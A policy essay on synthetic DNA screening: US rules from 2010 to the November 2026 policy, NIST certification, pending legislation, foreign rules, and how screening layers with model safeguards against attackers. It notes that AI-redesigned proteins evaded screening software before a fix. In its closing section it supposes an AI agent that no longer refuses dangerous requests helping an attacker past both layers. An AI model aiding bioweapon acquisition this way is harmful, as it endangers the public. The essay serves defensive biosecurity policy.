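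Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when screening flags an order, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A vaccine researcher whose order was flagged would probably get her gene after some questions and a delay.

The supplier also keeps a record of the order. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* argues that records matter even when no single sequence would raise concern, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone could trace it. Records also help investigators after an attack.

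Reporting refused orders is just as important, because an attacker can try more than one supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on DNA security, say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A supplier picked at random would then have a 72% chance of refusing it (0.8 × 0.9). If refusals were independent and nobody reported them, an attacker who tried five suppliers would still have about an 81% chance of finding one that accepted (1 − 0.72<sup>5</sup>). If suppliers reported every refusal, the attacker's first attempt would have a 72% chance of being reported to the authorities.

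*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists several free screening tools, including the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA. The main costs are lost sales and the staff time needed to investigate flagged orders. Gammack complains that a competitor who skips the checks may win the order.

### A flaw and a quick repair

Comparing orders with known dangerous sequences works less well if a dangerous protein's sequence differs from the known ones. Proteins with different sequences can have the same function, and biological design tools are good at finding such alternatives.

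In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a computer-based study in *Science* in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past the software used to screen synthetic DNA orders. The researchers did not show that these proteins would be dangerous if made. The makers of the software released fixes before the paper appeared, the Hindustan Times reports, and the updated tools caught most of the redesigned sequences.

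This fix was about as quick as a change to a safeguard can be. The software's makers could act without a legislature or a consultation, and suppliers had the fix before attackers could read about the flaw. But it didn't catch everything, and it doesn't help a supplier that never installs it. Someone also has to pay for the next fix. Monrad and colleagues think that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are patched further.

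### American rules from 2010 to 2026

The American government has been much slower than the software makers. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that someone could build a virus without a sample of it. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for its members (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

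HHS published draft guidance in November 2009, received 22 responses, and issued the final *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in October 2010. Compliance was voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made the familiar argument that voluntary guidelines adapt more easily than regulations.

HHS took 13 years to replace its voluntary guidance, even though it was easy to change. The replacement, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), was still voluntary, but it had a wider scope and added recommendations for makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The delay suggests that voluntary rules keep up with technology only if someone is assigned to revise them by a set date.

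Under Biden's 2023 order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government could therefore influence suppliers without regulating them, but it relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own screening.

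In May 2025 Trump's order on biological research required agencies to revise or replace the framework by that August. The government missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent the science office questions, including whether it was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress.

The delay left suppliers facing a stricter standard in the old framework, due on 13 October 2026. It would require them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if those sequences resemble nothing on a government list. Officials had promised guidance on how to meet the standard, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that it had still not appeared on 2 October. Suppliers could either wait or spend money on a standard that nobody had explained, in a framework the government had promised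 to replace. The replacement arrived 23 days after the stricter standard fell due.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still ties screening requirements to federal funding but no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances that they comply. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from a certified "Adherent Supplier".

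According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier that wants certification must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified
- check the customer's identity and legitimacy
- report suspicious orders that it cannot resolve
- keep its records for at least eight years

The screener, the system or service that examines the sequence, reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier cannot quietly dismiss a warning to make a sale. NIST will standardise the timing and procedure of these reports.

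NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and verifies the screeners. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers. HHS works with the Department of Agriculture to publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Benchtop machines need their own rule because no supplier sees what a laboratory prints with them. Under the policy, a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It may work offline only in limited circumstances that NIST has verified. These conditions don't apply to machines that laboratories already own. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, notes that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy these machines back but doesn't require it.

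The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they should be in full force by about 11 October 2027, 29 months after Trump signed the order. Some of the wait is unavoidable, since nobody can buy from certified suppliers until NIST has written the standards and tested the screeners.

An institution that breaks the rules faces much the same penalties as under the July policy on dangerous research, including losing eligibility for federal funding for up to five years. A university therefore has a strong reason to route every DNA purchase through an office that checks the list. A supplier's main penalty would presumably be removal from the list and the loss of federally funded customers.

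| Question | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | HHS recommends; each supplier chooses | The White House science office | The White House, with technical standards from NIST |
| What triggers a duty? | Nothing | Federal life-science funding | Federal life-science funding |
| Who checks compliance? | Nobody outside the company | Mainly the supplier itself | NIST tests screeners and suppliers; HHS lists those that qualify |
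| What happens on a breach? | Nothing | A threat to federal funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| How fast can the rule change? | HHS took 13 years | Replaced after two and a half years | NIST can update the technical parts; review of the whole at least every four years |

This design is more agile than that of any earlier American screening rule. The duty to buy from a certified supplier can stay the same for years while NIST changes the list, the algorithm and the tests. If researchers found another flaw like the one reported in the Microsoft-led study, NIST could test whether each screener had fixed it, and a screener that had not could lose its verification.

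The policy's weak point is money, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Wang reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST had to do a lot quickly without guaranteed funding. If NIST cannot afford to update its tests, suppliers will be certified using tests for outdated threats. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected university biosafety officers to have a heavy workload too.

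Esvelt also objected to the 50-nucleotide limit. Shorter pieces escape the requirement, and one supplier may not know what a customer has bought from another. Monrad and colleagues agree that advances in genome assembly have made it unsafe to rely on screening only gene-length orders, and they want methods that work on ever shorter pieces. A lower limit would catch more but also produce more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to match something harmless by chance.

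### Buyers without federal money

A privately funded company, a foundation's laboratory or a person working at home can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The policy states the hope that suppliers will apply the checks to all orders, but nothing requires them to. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for certification, so its prices may be lower.

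The public list of certified suppliers makes this gap slightly worse. Honest buyers need the list, but it also helps attackers guess which suppliers are uncertified. Monrad and colleagues want rules that leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That is difficult while certification is optional and would be much easier if every supplier had to screen orders.

Many DNA suppliers want a law requiring screening. On 3 June 2026 an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping across the United States (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, says the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and the heads of American DNA companies (FAI, 2026). The letter asked Congress to act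 "this session" and to set one national standard so that companies would not face conflicting state laws. California's AB 1864, for example, proposed similar requirements within that state.

The AI companies' support is welcome, but the duties would fall on another industry. The DNA companies' support is stronger evidence that the rule is workable, because they would have to carry it out. They may also gain from the rule. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that regulated firms shape a rule to suit themselves. A costly standard could drive out small suppliers as well as careless ones. Free software and a public test open to any supplier would reduce that danger, though a small firm would still need someone to investigate flagged orders.

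The main bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier selling to customers in the United States to screen orders, whoever pays for them. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests of that screening, and direct a review of the government's powers over biosecurity. According to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a separate bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

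Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and seek to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Under its plan, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including on sequences designed by AI. This process would be slower than a software patch, but a new president could not cancel the law by executive order.

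### Rules in other countries

Synthetic DNA is easy to ship, so a national screening rule leaves a gap abroad. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried that the American policy applies only within the United States. It may still affect some foreign suppliers, because those that want to sell to American universities will need certification. Hopkins thinks such conditions on access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. The incentive is weaker for suppliers that sell mainly in their own region.

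Britain is considering whether to make its screening guidance compulsory, and the proposed EU Biotech Act would set common rules for member states. Hopkins writes that New Zealand is also developing screening rules. If these jurisdictions adopt different lists of dangerous sequences, an international supplier will have to run several checks on the same order. Hopkins recommends aligning American requirements with international technical standards, so that one good test would meet the requirements of several governments.

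### Which attackers each layer could stop

DNA screening is one layer of the strategy that Steph Guerra's team at RAND set out in August 2026. It serves the strategy's aim of controlling dangerous materials, while model guardrails mostly serve the aim of managing access to dangerous information. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each layer could do against three kinds of attacker.

| Layer | Beginner acting alone | Trained scientist or small group | State weapons programme |
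|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on hosted models | Could stop or delay him, unless he switches to an open-weight model | Limited, because many of the questions resemble ordinary research | Very little |
| Managed access to tools and data | Strong, since he has no institution or project | Moderate; a real post may satisfy the checks | Little |
| DNA screening | Strong where suppliers have to screen | Moderate; a flag prompts questions and leaves a record | Little, because a state can make its own DNA |
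| Early detection and response | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Tracing an attack to its source | Weak if he doesn't expect to survive or escape | Some deterrent | Probably the strongest deterrent |

Screening is most valuable against people who have learned something from a chatbot but have no laboratory of their own. They are also the most likely to gain from a general-purpose model, so screening complements model guardrails. A trained scientist has more options. Gronvall pointed out that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier, and she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural outbreak. Sentinel Bio is starting to address some of the other routes around screening, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

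Layers of defense add less protection if the same attackers tend to get past each one. If a model's safeguards and DNA screening each independently stopped 90% of attackers, only 1% would get past both. But someone skilled enough to defeat a chatbot's filters may also be better at deceiving a supplier, and an AI agent that no longer refuses dangerous requests could help with both. In the worst case, the same 10% would get past both layers. A government can investigate this by having one red team attempt the whole sequence, from questioning a model to ordering a harmless stand-in for dangerous DNA, instead of testing each layer separately.
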